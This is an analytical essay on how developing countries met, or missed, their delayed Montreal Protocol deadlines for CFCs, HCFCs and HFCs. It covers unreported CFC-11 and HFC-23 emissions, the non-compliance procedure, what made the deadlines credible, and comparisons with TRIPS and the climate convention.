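In 2010 China, Saudi Arabia and Mozambique reached the same CFC limit as the United States, zero apart from permitted exceptions, while still in the group of developing countries. Their obligations converged with those of rich countries because the scheduled date had arrived. The five countries that did leave the group had fewer than 30 million people in total, so their departures contributed almost nothing to convergence worldwide.

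With a fixed date, the parties don't have to judge when a country is ready. The dispute over China suggests that such a judgement might have gone badly. If China's ban on CFCs had depended on its leaving the developing-country group, China could have postponed the ban by objecting to an agenda item.

But each date applies only to specific obligations. The parties wrote separate delays for HCFCs, methyl bromide and HFCs, and in UNEP's current text each delay applies to any "Party operating under paragraph 1 of this Article". They gave each delay to the same group without checking again whether its members qualified. Saudi Arabia therefore has until 2028 to freeze its HFC consumption, although most rich countries had to make their first cut in 2019. The parties did divide the group for HFCs, but they gave some of its richest members more time than Mozambique.

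The parties could have reconsidered the list whenever they added a family of chemicals, since no country had yet been promised a delay for those chemicals. But that would have reopened the question they gave up on in 1992, and they needed the votes of the countries on the list to reach an agreement.

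## Did developing countries meet their deadlines?

Nearly all developing countries met their deadlines, according to their own reports. They ended their CFC consumption by 2010, apart from a few exemptions, and almost all of those already bound by an HFC limit have kept to it. But scientists measuring the atmosphere have twice found thousands of tonnes a year of emissions of a controlled chemical that governments had not reported. The first chemical was CFC-11, and scientists traced much of the unreported amount to eastern China. The second was HFC-23. Its unreported emissions continue, and scientists have located the sources of less than half of them.

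Reported consumption and measured emissions can differ without anyone breaking a rule. The treaty counts production and trade, but a chemical reaches the atmosphere only when it escapes. A refrigerator filled with CFC-12 in 1998 added to its country's consumption that year and might have leaked in 2015, when the limit was zero. Scientists can prove a breach only by showing that emissions are higher than old equipment could produce.

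### CFCs

Developing countries' CFC baselines totalled roughly 160,000 weighted tonnes a year, of which China accounted for more than a third. In November 1998, eight months before the freeze, UNEP's executive director, Klaus Töpfer, told the parties that projects backed by the Multilateral Fund had eliminated about 117,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances. According to UNEP's *Report of the 10th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1998), the countries he urged to fulfil their obligations were in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Russia had nearly half of the world's CFC production capacity. The treaty's first large compliance problem was therefore among countries on the rich countries' schedule.

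By the time the freeze began, the Fund had paid about $900 million to more than 110 developing countries to help them phase out more than half of their consumption (edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*). In 1999, 2005 and 2007, developing countries as a group reported less CFC consumption than their limits allowed.

The largest producers met the 2010 deadline early. China closed its last plants making CFCs for general use in July 2007, two and a half years ahead, and India stopped in August 2008. After that, countries that relied on imports could hardly miss the deadline, because almost nobody could legally sell them CFCs.

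The main exception was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. For 2010 the parties let several developing countries use a total of about 2,000 tonnes for inhalers, a little over 1 per cent of the combined baseline. China received nearly half. The exemptions shrank each year, and China's last one covered 2015.

### HCFCs and HFCs

Developing countries seem to have been ahead of schedule in the next phase-out, judging by HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC. Their production of it for the uses that the treaty limits fell by about half between 2012 and 2023, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report by the treaty's scientific advisers (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). The limit in force since 2020 required a cut of 35 per cent. The comparison is rough, because that limit covers all HCFCs and is measured from average levels in 2009 and 2010.

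At least four developing countries were late in meeting the 2013 freeze: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Guatemala, Libya and North Korea. It is too early to judge whether countries met the 67.5 per cent cut that took effect in 2025, because governments had until the end of September 2026 to report that year's figures.

Total world production of HCFC-22 meanwhile rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023, to almost 1.2 million tonnes, because developing countries are using more of it as a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. The treaty does not limit that use.

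The first HFC limit for most developing countries was a freeze at the baseline, which took effect in 2024. In its October 2026 briefing, the Ozone Secretariat concluded that almost all parties had met their first targets. It also found that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with enough data had consumption above their baselines. That doesn't contradict the Secretariat, because some of EIA's figures were for 2023, before the freeze applied. But eight of the 14 already had approved HFC plans, so an agreement with the Fund did not guarantee that a country would start below its limit.

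China affects the total most. In September 2026 its vice minister of ecology and environment, Xu Bijiu, said that China had cut its HFC use by 759 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with its baseline since accepting the Kigali Amendment in 2021 (Xinhua, *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify*, 2026). This must be a running total, because a cut of that size in a single year would have left China at about 16 per cent of its baseline. Spread over five years, it averages about 17 per cent below baseline, close to the 15 per cent that EIA's figures imply for 2023.

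### What happens when a country misses a limit

Every country must report its production, imports and exports of each controlled substance within nine months of the end of the year. The Ozone Secretariat calculates consumption from these figures and compares it with the country's limit.

Trade licences provide a second check. The Montreal Amendment of 1997 requires parties to license imports and exports of these chemicals, so a government should know about a shipment before it arrives. If one country reports exporting 50 tonnes to a neighbour that reports importing 20, the Secretariat can ask both about the difference.

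By late 2024, 154 of the 160 parties to the Kigali Amendment had set up licensing for HFCs, according to *出席「蒙特婁議定書第三十六次締約方會議」報告* (盧, 2025), a Taiwanese official's account of the 2024 meeting. The other six, Angola, Bahrain, Djibouti, Kenya, San Marino and the United Arab Emirates, had until the end of March 2025 to report progress.

When a country exceeds its limit, the Secretariat refers the case to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten governments, two from each region. The committee asks the country for an explanation and an action plan with yearly targets. The Meeting of the Parties then usually adopts the plan as a formal decision.

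The parties agreed in 1992 that they could respond to non-compliance by offering help, issuing a caution, or suspending some of a country's privileges under the treaty, such as trade in the chemicals or access to the Fund. They normally combine help with a caution and hold suspension in reserve. A country with a national funding agreement can also lose part of its grant.

Libya's HCFC case shows how lenient a plan can be. Its baseline was 118.4 weighted tonnes. It consumed 144 tonnes in 2013, the first year of the freeze, and 122.4 tonnes in 2014, when it was in a civil war. In November 2015 the parties found it in non-compliance and accepted this schedule:

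| Years | Treaty limit (tonnes) | Libya's target (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 106.5 | 122.4 |
| 2016–17 | 106.5 | 118.4 |
| 2018–19 | 106.5 | 106.5 |
| 2020–21 | 76.95 | 76.95 |

The plan gave Libya three more years to make the 10 per cent cut due in 2015, but it did not postpone the next cut. Libya also agreed to enforce import quotas and to ban purchases of air conditioners containing HCFCs. As long as it kept to the plan, the other parties would treat it as a member in good standing, and it could still get money from the Fund. If it failed, they would consider asking exporting countries to stop supplying HCFCs to Libya, which made none of its own and so depended on imports.

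A plan like this makes sense if the government is willing but has lost control of its imports. Cutting Libya off in 2015 would have left air conditioner owners without refrigerant and given smugglers more customers. But other governments can now expect similar patience.

Cases of non-compliance still arise every year. In November 2025 the parties adopted nine decisions proposed by the Implementation Committee, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The committee also deals with late data and missing licensing systems, so the number of decisions is not a count of countries over their limits.

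The parties can also postpone a case, as they did for Saint Lucia and the other countries whose HFC baselines the pandemic had lowered. EIA accepted that the deferral applied but was still "deeply concerned" by how far Saint Lucia had exceeded the limit.

All of this is based on figures that governments report themselves. The procedure works well for a country like Libya, which reported its own excess, but a government cannot report a secret factory it doesn't know about.

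### Illegal trade

Different deadlines for rich and poor countries give smugglers an opportunity, because a chemical can be cheap and legal in one country and banned or heavily taxed in another. At the 1995 US tax rate, a smuggler avoided $160 in tax on each 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled because the treaty does not count recycled material.

Illegal trade has returned with HFCs. After the European Union cut its supply faster than the treaty required, prices rose and traders smuggled in cheaper refrigerant.

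Licences help only if customs officers can tell what is in a cylinder and if exporting and importing countries compare their records. In November 2026 the parties discussed better licensing, reporting and information sharing to combat illegal trade. They could not agree even on additional voluntary tools, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and will try again in 2027.

### CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, so the only large source should have been old foam and equipment, which leak less as they age and disappear. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling at least as fast as before.

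The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. A team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported this in *Nature* in May 2018 and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000) since 2012, or roughly a quarter.

The team also considered innocent explanations. Demolishing old buildings might have released more CFC-11 from foam, but the team judged that this could not have happened fast enough. Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could also have slowed the decline. The team found that these changes might make the true increase in emissions as little as half its estimate, but would not explain all of it.

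Two observations suggested that the extra CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which meant the source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the air with the most CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases that come mainly from eastern Asia.

Finding the source required stations closer to it. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan, measure the air many times a day. They record a background level when the wind comes from the open ocean and a spike when it has crossed an industrial region. Scientists use weather models to trace the path of the air in each spike, then calculate which pattern of emissions best fits thousands of such readings.

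Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in May 2019. Emissions from eastern China had averaged about 6,400 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and 13,400 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017. The increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase anywhere else they could measure, but the stations could detect emissions from only a small part of the world, so the rest of the rise remained unexplained.

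Foam production was a likely use of the CFC-11. In July 2018 EIA reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its researchers they used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, whose supply was shrinking as China followed its HCFC phase-out schedule. The HCFC phase-out may therefore have made it more profitable to violate the earlier CFC phase-out.

China's government responded quickly but doubted that the problem was so large. Inspectors visited more than a thousand companies in 2018 and found CFC-11 at only about ten. The government then shut down illegal production sites, opened testing laboratories and tightened supervision of plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. A court later convicted a foam company and its manager of using CFC-11 illegally.

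Emissions fell, whichever of these steps were responsible. In 2021, Montzka's group and another led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University estimated that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes. WMO published the treaty scientists' account, *Report on the unexpected emissions of CFC-11*, the same year.

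The treaty's members stopped most of the illegal emissions within about a year of the first public report, without sanctions. But the illegal production had gone on for at least five years before that without any government or treaty body noticing. The quantities Chinese inspectors found were far too small to account for the emissions, so much of the production remains unexplained. Some of the CFC-11 is still in the foam and will leak for decades.

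The parties never found China in non-compliance over this production. China's reported consumption was within its limit, and its government treated the production as a crime by private companies. The formal procedure had no official figure for that production to compare with the limit.

### HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22. IISD describes it as the longest-lived and most potent greenhouse gas among HFCs, with 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century and a lifetime of 222 years. Factories can destroy it in a high-temperature incinerator, but this costs money and gives them nothing to sell.

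The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC-22 production, "to the extent practicable". The rule applied from 2020, or from ratification if that was later, with no extra delay for developing countries. By the end of 2023, it had applied for more than a year to every country that reported HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production.

Factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, and governments reported that only 1,003 tonnes escaped, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). The panel estimated that other known sources released between 500 and 2,500 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements imply total emissions of about 14,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. About 10,000 tonnes therefore remain unexplained, with the same effect on the climate as 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

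The atmospheric figure can be roughly checked by hand. One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. In 2023 the concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion, an increase of about 12,000 tonnes. Emissions also had to replace the roughly 2,100 tonnes that natural processes destroyed, which was about 1/222 of the 36.8 parts per trillion already there. That puts total emissions at about 14,100 tonnes. Using a more detailed model, Montzka and colleagues calculated 14,200 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 700 tonnes.

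A measurement error is therefore an unlikely explanation. Reports and measurements also agreed well from 1995 to 2014, differing by an average of 700 tonnes a year. For part of that time, the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and verified that they did so. The gap opened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within four or five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported destroying over 15,000 tonnes a year more than before.

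That timing suggests, but does not prove, that factories destroyed less than they reported. A new source could have appeared in the same years, but TEAP looked for one and found no process or use that had grown enough since 2015 to matter.

At least some of the reported destruction was real, because from 2015 to 2019 the gap averaged about 4,000 tonnes a year less than the amount developing countries reported destroying. Global emissions have also fallen by about 16 per cent from their peak in 2018 and 2019, even though factories are making more HCFC-22.

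Regional measurements for 2023 show large differences from what governments reported:

| Area | Reported HFC-23 emissions (tonnes) | Estimated from the air (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 (eastern China only) |
| South Korea | 0 | 230 ± 20 |
| Japan | 0.04 | 100 ± 70 (western Japan only) |
| North Korea | 8 | 10 ± 10 |
| World | 959 | 14,200 ± 700 |

The reported figures cover only factories that make HCFCs and HFCs, while the estimates cover every source, so some difference between the two columns is expected, but the difference for China is too big to explain that way. Eastern China alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap. Readings from a station in Guangzhou, in southern China, give a similar figure for the region, so the result does not depend on Gosan.

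Rich countries also under-report their emissions. Measurements in north-western Europe imply about 150 tonnes a year, but only roughly 20 are reported to the UN climate convention. The relative error is large, but the unreported emissions add only about 1 per cent to the global gap.

Scientists still don't know where more than half of the gap comes from. No regional estimates exist after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, but these countries reported only about 7 per cent of the HFC-23 generated in 2023, or about 1,700 tonnes. If that figure is right, they could not account for the gap even if they released all of it. More likely sources are parts of China whose air doesn't reach Gosan, and factories or processes that nobody has reported. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel questions whether governments' data include every source.

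The discussion of HFC-23 was among the most heated at the parties' 2024 meeting, according to IISD, but their decisions have been mild. In *Decision XXXVII/2*, from November 2025, the parties invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain, voluntarily, how they calculate their emissions. China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent information. In November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share atmospheric measurements, again voluntarily, and asked their scientists for more analysis, but did not open a case against anyone.

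One reason may be that a case would be hard to win. The treaty's wording, "to the extent practicable", sets no numerical limit. The Fund's projects aim to keep HFC-23 emissions to 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, and the world figure is a little over 1 per cent, but the treaty does not make 0.1 per cent a legal limit. An emissions estimate for eastern China also does not identify which factory released the gas.

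### Why reports miss so much

A national report can omit a secret factory, as with CFC-11, or understate a known factory's emissions. It also contains little information about chemicals that factories use as raw materials, some of which escape. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) notes that the 2022 scientific assessment found larger emissions of these chemicals than expected. The parties discussed such uses in November 2025 but did not reach agreement.

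Even honest reports may not be comparable. TEAP could not confirm that all countries use the same method for HFC-23, or fully explain why average emissions per plant differ so much. In 2024, China reported an average of about 41 tonnes for each of its 23 facilities, while India reported zero. Mexico's single plant went from 128.5 tonnes in 2021 to less than half a kilogram in 2024. Good incinerators or a change in what the plant counts could explain that drop.

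More stations would help to settle such questions. The regional estimates available for 2023 add up to only 6,100 tonnes of HFC-23, or 43 per cent of the world total, and large areas have no station close enough to measure their emissions. Gosan was useful partly because it is downwind of China but in another country, so nobody needed China's permission to take the measurements.

At their November 2026 meeting, the parties considered new monitoring stations in regions with little coverage, particularly in the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they acknowledged the need but disagreed about the terms for potential host countries. They discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, who could use the data, and who would be liable if something went wrong.

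Some of these are practical problems, since a station needs trained staff and steady funding for decades to be of much use. Control of the data is more delicate, because a government that hosts a station may be helping to collect evidence against its own factories or its neighbour's. If it doesn't host one, its reported figures are harder to challenge. The meeting ended without a decision on the stations.

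## What made the deadlines credible?

A deadline is credible if, when it arrives, each side does better by keeping it and expects the others to keep it too. Developing countries had to prefer giving up CFCs in 2010 to continuing with them, and rich countries had to prefer holding them to that date to offering more time or money. Nearly all developing countries stopped on time, according to their own reports, but in 2000 DeSombre still considered it an open question whether they would, and at what price.

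She had reason to doubt it, because a country that may use CFCs for another decade can build more factories that depend on them, then argue that it needs more time or money. The table gives an invented example in millions of dollars. Switching to substitutes costs the country 7, and it receives a grant of 6 if it complies. If it misses the deadline, it loses 3 in trade.

| Situation | Result if it complies | Result if it misses the date |
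|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 7 | −1 | −3 |
| The country has built more CFC factories, so switching costs 10 | −4 | −3 |
| Switching costs 7, but donors will add 4 to win over a country that is late | −1 | 0 |

The country complies at a cost of 7 but prefers to miss the date at a cost of 10. If it expects a second offer from donors, it misses the date on purpose, loses 3 in trade, and then collects 10 for a switch that costs 7.

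Donors might think one country's compliance is worth the extra 4. But if 100 countries are watching, each has a reason to wait for the same offer, and the extra cost could reach 400. Donors then do better by refusing, as long as the countries believe they will refuse.

Some developing countries did gain bargaining power in the 1990s. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons, and DeSombre argues that growing production put such countries in a stronger position to demand money. Malaysia indicated in 1999 that it would have to delay its planned CFC phase-out until more funding was available. Dependence on HCFCs also became an argument against limiting them. According to UNEP's *Report of the Preparatory Meeting for the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), several delegates objected that their countries had invested heavily in converting from CFCs to HCFCs, and that early limits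 would make the new equipment obsolete.

### Cheap substitutes

Countries may have complied anyway because the date became easy to meet. If a substitute costs no more than the CFC it replaces, companies will switch without much pressure, and their government has little to bargain with. In November 1998, eight months before developing countries' first CFC limit, the treaty's technical experts reported that cost-effective options existed for virtually every use of CFCs, according to UNEP. One developing country said it could phase out CFCs by 2001. DeSombre adds that Mexico and Venezuela had shown early interest in following the rich countries' schedule.

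But several delegates at the 1998 meeting called the high cost of substitutes a major obstacle. Another complained that CFCs were so cheap and plentiful that companies had little reason to convert. A substitute can be cost-effective in a new factory but expensive for someone who owns old equipment. DeSombre reports that adapting a car's air conditioner to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800 in the United States. Price was still a problem after the ban, when some Chinese foam makers used illegal CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

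Some scholars go further and argue that much of the reduction would have happened without the treaty. In a 1997 statistical study, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting voluntarily in its own interest. They suggested that the treaty may largely have formalized what governments were already prepared to do. Most OECD countries stopped using the chemicals sooner than the Protocol required, which seems to support this view and could mean that its limits were easy for them to meet.

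DeSombre replies that industry would not have changed so fundamentally without international regulation. The argument is also weaker for developing countries. Murdoch and Sandler studied a period before any of the developing countries' deadlines. In December 1995 UNEP's executive director, Elizabeth Dowdeswell, warned that consumption had risen rapidly in some developing countries (UNEP, *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1995), so those countries were not then giving up the chemicals voluntarily. They might have done so later, as substitutes improved, but probably not all of them by 2010.

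### Shrinking supply

Rich countries stopped using CFCs fourteen years before developing countries had to. This could have made the later deadline easier to keep, because manufacturers design new equipment for their largest markets and chemical plants close when they lose customers. By 1998 UNEP had started a pledge by companies not to make or sell new CFC-based equipment in developing countries.

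In May 1995, developing countries were concerned that if rich countries cut their HCFC use, HCFCs would become less economical for them as a replacement for CFCs, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Eleventh Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1995).

For CFCs, however, the 1995 figures support the opposite conclusion. The treaty's expert panel, TEAP, estimated that developing countries' own plants produced about 78,000 tonnes a year of CFCs and the other chemicals the treaty covered as of 1990. Developing countries without plants would need to import about 70,000 tonnes. UNEP recorded that producers in rich countries could supply all of these imports with about 45 per cent of the output the treaty still allowed them. Their total allowance was therefore roughly 155,000 tonnes, more than twice what importers needed.

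The rich countries' early phase-out probably made CFCs cheaper elsewhere at first, because producers in those countries had lost their customers at home. It also freed up old equipment, and delegates complained in 1995 and 1998 that traders were dumping used refrigerators and other CFC-based products in developing countries. According to DeSombre, some companies from rich countries set up joint ventures in developing countries to continue production.

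The supply of CFCs tightened later, largely because the parties reduced rich countries' export allowance in step with developing countries' own limits. Rich countries phasing out CFCs first did not tighten supply without that rule.

### Early limits

A government that waited until 2009 to act on CFCs would have broken the treaty long before the 2010 ban. A country with a baseline of 6,000 tonnes had to cut its use to 3,000 tonnes by 2005 and 900 by 2007. If it was still using 6,000 tonnes in 2005, the other parties would know it was behind schedule five years before the ban, while there was time to help.

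The steps also reduced what a country could gain by holding out. By 2007 this country would have made 85 per cent of its cut and paid for most of the conversion. It could still threaten to keep using the last 900 tonnes, but donors would pay less to prevent that than to prevent the use of 6,000.

The first limit seems to have focused attention as it approached. At the 1998 meeting, many developing countries repeated their commitment to the 1999 freeze. UNEP's executive director, Klaus Töpfer, said that countries had previously been encouraged to take part but were now obliged to comply, and he wanted the Multilateral Fund to reconsider its priorities accordingly.

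But meeting an early limit does not prove that a country is ready for the next one. Belarus and Ukraine followed the rich countries' schedule, which allowed them 25 per cent of their CFC baseline in 1995 and nothing in 1996. According to UNEP, the Implementation Committee found that both complied in 1995 but would not in 1996. Both were in serious economic difficulty, and their consumption may have fallen because factories were producing less, while the remaining equipment still needed CFCs.

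### Payment for results

A developing country with a national funding agreement could lose part of its grant if it exceeded a yearly limit. This gave it a reason to comply every year, even when CFCs were cheaper than substitutes.

The Fund's managers also made it less profitable to become more dependent on ozone-depleting chemicals. DeSombre reports that they refused to pay for converting or closing plants built after August 1995, and that they would fund the conversion or closure of a production plant only if the country showed that its overall consumption of the chemicals was falling.

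As the first deadline approached in early 1999, the Fund had approved projects that it expected to end more than 119,000 weighted tonnes of consumption, but only about a third of that reduction had taken place. The unfinished projects could still give governments a reason to comply, since a country that broke the freeze would have put future payments at risk.

Payments can also weaken a deadline. DeSombre warns of moral hazard, where a government may put off changes it would otherwise make because it expects someone else to pay for them. Malaysia's statement about delay illustrates the bargaining this can encourage. Payments also support a deadline only if donors keep making them. In 1995 several delegates complained that the demands on developing countries had grown while the money fell short of what they expected. Donors had by then paid about 85 per cent of what they owed, which the Fund's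 chairman called a very high share for a United Nations fund.

Russia's case gives some idea of what might have happened without the Fund. Russia had to end CFC consumption in 1996 like other industrial countries, and it could not claim money from the Fund. In December 1995 its delegate asked for more time, for help from the Global Environment Facility (GEF, a separate environmental fund), and for a special status for countries moving away from planned economies. The Implementation Committee offered a plan with close monitoring and limits on trade, but Russia objected to both.

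A World Bank director told the meeting that closing Russia's CFC plants was among the world's most cost-effective ways to reduce CFCs, but that Russia would be "tied to chlorofluorocarbons" unless someone filled the funding gap. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and in 1998 the World Bank was still working with it to end production in 2000.

Russia had a fixed date, interim limits and access to the same substitutes as everyone else, but still failed to comply on time. Its economy had also collapsed, so the lack of early funding is not the only possible cause. But developing countries might have struggled similarly if they had had to pay for the conversion themselves.

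### Export markets

Exporters had their own reason to give up CFCs. A refrigerator manufacturer risked losing foreign customers as other countries banned products containing CFCs, and it could press its government to comply for the same reason. The best evidence comes from South Korea, where manufacturers gave up CFCs to keep their foreign customers even though the country was already a party to the treaty.

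This pressure reached only part of the economy. A refrigerator repair shop in Nigeria and an Indian factory that sold only at home had no foreign customers to lose. Many smaller countries used CFCs mainly for repairs.

Competition in export markets can even work against a deadline. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a strawberry came from a treated field, so a farmer who could keep using methyl bromide would have had an advantage over one who could not. In 1995 one delegate said the final date for rich countries would depend on parallel action by developing countries, because limits on methyl bromide would seriously affect farmers' competitiveness.

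### Dates that stood unless the parties changed them

The parties can move a deadline through an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, the adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

Suppose that 140 developing countries and 45 others vote. A two-thirds majority is 124 votes. The developing countries could reach that number alone, but to postpone a deadline they would also need 23 of the other 45. To bring a deadline forward, the 45 would need 79 developing countries to vote with them. If neither side can get enough votes, the existing date stands.

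A company could therefore plan around the 2010 deadline without knowing who would win the next negotiation. A government that wanted more time had to persuade most of the countries that had already given up the chemicals, whose companies were selling substitutes. It also had to act early, because the parties circulated proposed adjustments at least six months before the meeting that would consider them.

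Adjustments also don't need ratification, which is slow. In May 1995, two and a half years after the parties adopted the Copenhagen Amendment, only 44 of the treaty's 148 members had ratified it, according to UNEP. If each extension had needed ratification, countries could have ended up with different deadlines for the same chemical.

The rule keeps a deadline in the treaty, but it doesn't ensure that factories close by then. It also makes lenient deadlines as hard to change as strict ones. A schedule that has become too slow stays in force until both groups see a benefit in bringing it forward, as they did for HCFCs in 2007.

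### The 1995 review

The parties' clearest opportunity to postpone the CFC deadline was the review due by 1995, when they could revise developing countries' schedule. Consumption was rising in some of those countries, and their first limit was still more than three years away.

At the preparatory meeting in Vienna that November, many delegates supported keeping the 2010 date but adding a "service tail", an allowance for maintaining old equipment after the ban. Only one delegate favoured applying the rich countries' faster Copenhagen schedule with a ten-year delay, which would have meant a ban in 2006. A negotiating group of 18 countries, half of them developing, narrowed the choice to 2010 with or without a tail.

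Even an allowance of 2.5 per cent of the baseline, the size of the later one for HCFCs, would have let developing countries use about 4,000 tonnes of CFCs a year after 2010. It would also have made smuggling harder to detect, because customs officers could no longer have treated every shipment of new CFCs as suspect.

When the full meeting began in December, several delegates objected to weakening a commitment that was only five years old. One warned that "tails" would set a bad precedent for other treaties. The scientists had also calculated that total ozone loss over the next 50 years would be about 9 per cent higher if the world produced extra CFCs equal to 20 per cent of 1992 output every year until 2002 and phased out this extra production by 2005.

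The parties agreed by consensus on a 2010 deadline without a tail. Under UNEP's *Annex I* (1995), developing countries kept a ten-year delay on the schedule agreed in London, so their deadline for CFCs did not change.

The parties did not necessarily value the 2010 date above everything else, since they negotiated CFCs, HCFCs and methyl bromide as a package and developing countries did well on the other two. Adding ten years to the rich countries' dates, one of the options considered, would have frozen developing countries' HCFC consumption in 2006, but the parties gave them until 2016. For methyl bromide, developing countries accepted only a freeze, with no end date. The parties also agreed that new limits would require more money for the Fund.

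Leniency on newer chemicals may therefore have helped to protect the CFC deadline, but it also let countries build up a dependence on HCFCs that the parties had to deal with in 2007.

### Relief after the pandemic

The pandemic had lowered some countries' HFC baselines, which gave them a better case for leniency. Cuba raised the problem, and in October 2023 the parties discussed possibly adjusting the treaty to address it.

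The United States proposed a narrower solution that would keep the limits but delay the Implementation Committee's review of the affected countries' compliance. The negotiators then had to decide which countries qualified. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they found 21 countries whose HFC use had fallen in 2020–22 compared with 2018–19. They also listed 21 countries that had told the Secretariat they were worried about their baselines. They considered including countries likely to exceed their baselines in 2024 but named none, because that would have meant guessing future consumption.

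The final decision covered eight countries. Barbados was not among them and disagreed with the years chosen to assess its case. The committee is waiting for 2026 data, which may not be available until September 2027, almost four years after the freeze began.

This was a real but limited concession. The parties did not raise anyone's limit, and a country outside the list could not use the decision as an excuse. In July 2024 they also decided to stop discussing extra money for countries seriously affected by the pandemic, because most parties did not support it.

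The risk is that the parties keep renewing a temporary deferral. Cuba said in 2023 that it might ask for the deferral to continue from 2026 to 2028. The parties can grant such a request by an ordinary decision, without changing the treaty's limits, so the rule for adjustments does not prevent this.

### The hot-country group's freeze

The original deal included a possible two-year postponement of the 2028 freeze for the ten developing countries with the latest HFC deadlines. In July 2024 India, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia proposed a decision asking TEAP what alternatives to HFCs would be available to the group before its freeze. Delegates negotiated the proposal in Bangkok that autumn under the heading "possible compliance deferral". They disagreed about whether TEAP should also report on successful conversions within the group, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *13th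 Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention* (2024). Such examples would make it harder to argue that conversion was impossible.

The parties did not grant a deferral. They asked only for updated information on the alternatives, including their cost, availability and safety standards. TEAP must include it in an assessment due on 31 December 2026, which the parties will consider in 2027.

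The 2028 date therefore still stands, but this is weaker evidence of credibility than the 1995 decision. The proposal did not ask for an immediate postponement of the freeze, so the parties have not yet had to refuse one. India and the Gulf states may have a stronger argument next year if the experts find that alternatives are scarce or expensive. They still have a reason to prepare for 2028, because the freeze will apply unless the parties decide otherwise.

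### Patents in the poorest countries

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, also began with a ten-year delay. It requires members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks, but the least-developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest countries, had until 2006 to apply most of its rules.

WTO members extended the deadline in 2005 to July 2013, in 2013 to July 2021, and in 2021 to July 2034. If the current date holds, the original ten-year delay will have lasted more than 38 years. A country that leaves the least-developed category before then loses the extension.

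The wording of TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, made extensions likely. Article 66 requires the agreement's council to grant one when a least-developed country makes a properly justified request, so members who want the deadline to hold have to find a reason to refuse. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that want more time have to win a vote.

The poorest countries also had less to gain from meeting the TRIPS deadline. A factory that converts from CFCs can eventually buy cheaper refrigerant and sell to more customers, whereas a country that enforces foreign drug patents may have to pay more for medicines until the patents expire. TRIPS had no interim targets for these countries and no fund that paid them for each step toward compliance. Rich countries lost little by agreeing to extensions because the poorest countries' markets were small.

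Other developing countries had firmer deadlines under the same agreement. They had to apply most of the rules by 2000 and could wait until 2005 to introduce product patents in fields where they had not previously granted them. They had no comparable right to extensions, and other members could bring trade disputes against them. India introduced product patents for medicines in 2005, despite strong opposition at home.

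The difference within TRIPS supports the view that the procedure for extending a deadline matters. But India also had a larger market and more exports to lose in a trade dispute than most of the poorest countries, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### The climate convention's lists

The 1992 United Nations climate convention divided countries into groups but set no date for the division to end. Its first annex lists the industrial countries, including Russia and others in Eastern Europe. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set numerical limits on emissions for countries in that group and none for developing countries.

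The convention makes developing countries' performance depend on whether rich countries provide money and technology, much like the provision that China and India helped to win in London in 1990. Such a provision cannot by itself explain the success with CFCs, since both treaties had one and only one of them produced a common obligation.

The climate convention had no schedule for developing countries to take on emissions limits. China did not have to accept Kyoto-style limits as its emissions grew, and the parties could not move a country to another list without its approval. Rich countries had no assurance that others would eventually follow them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' in the same period, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

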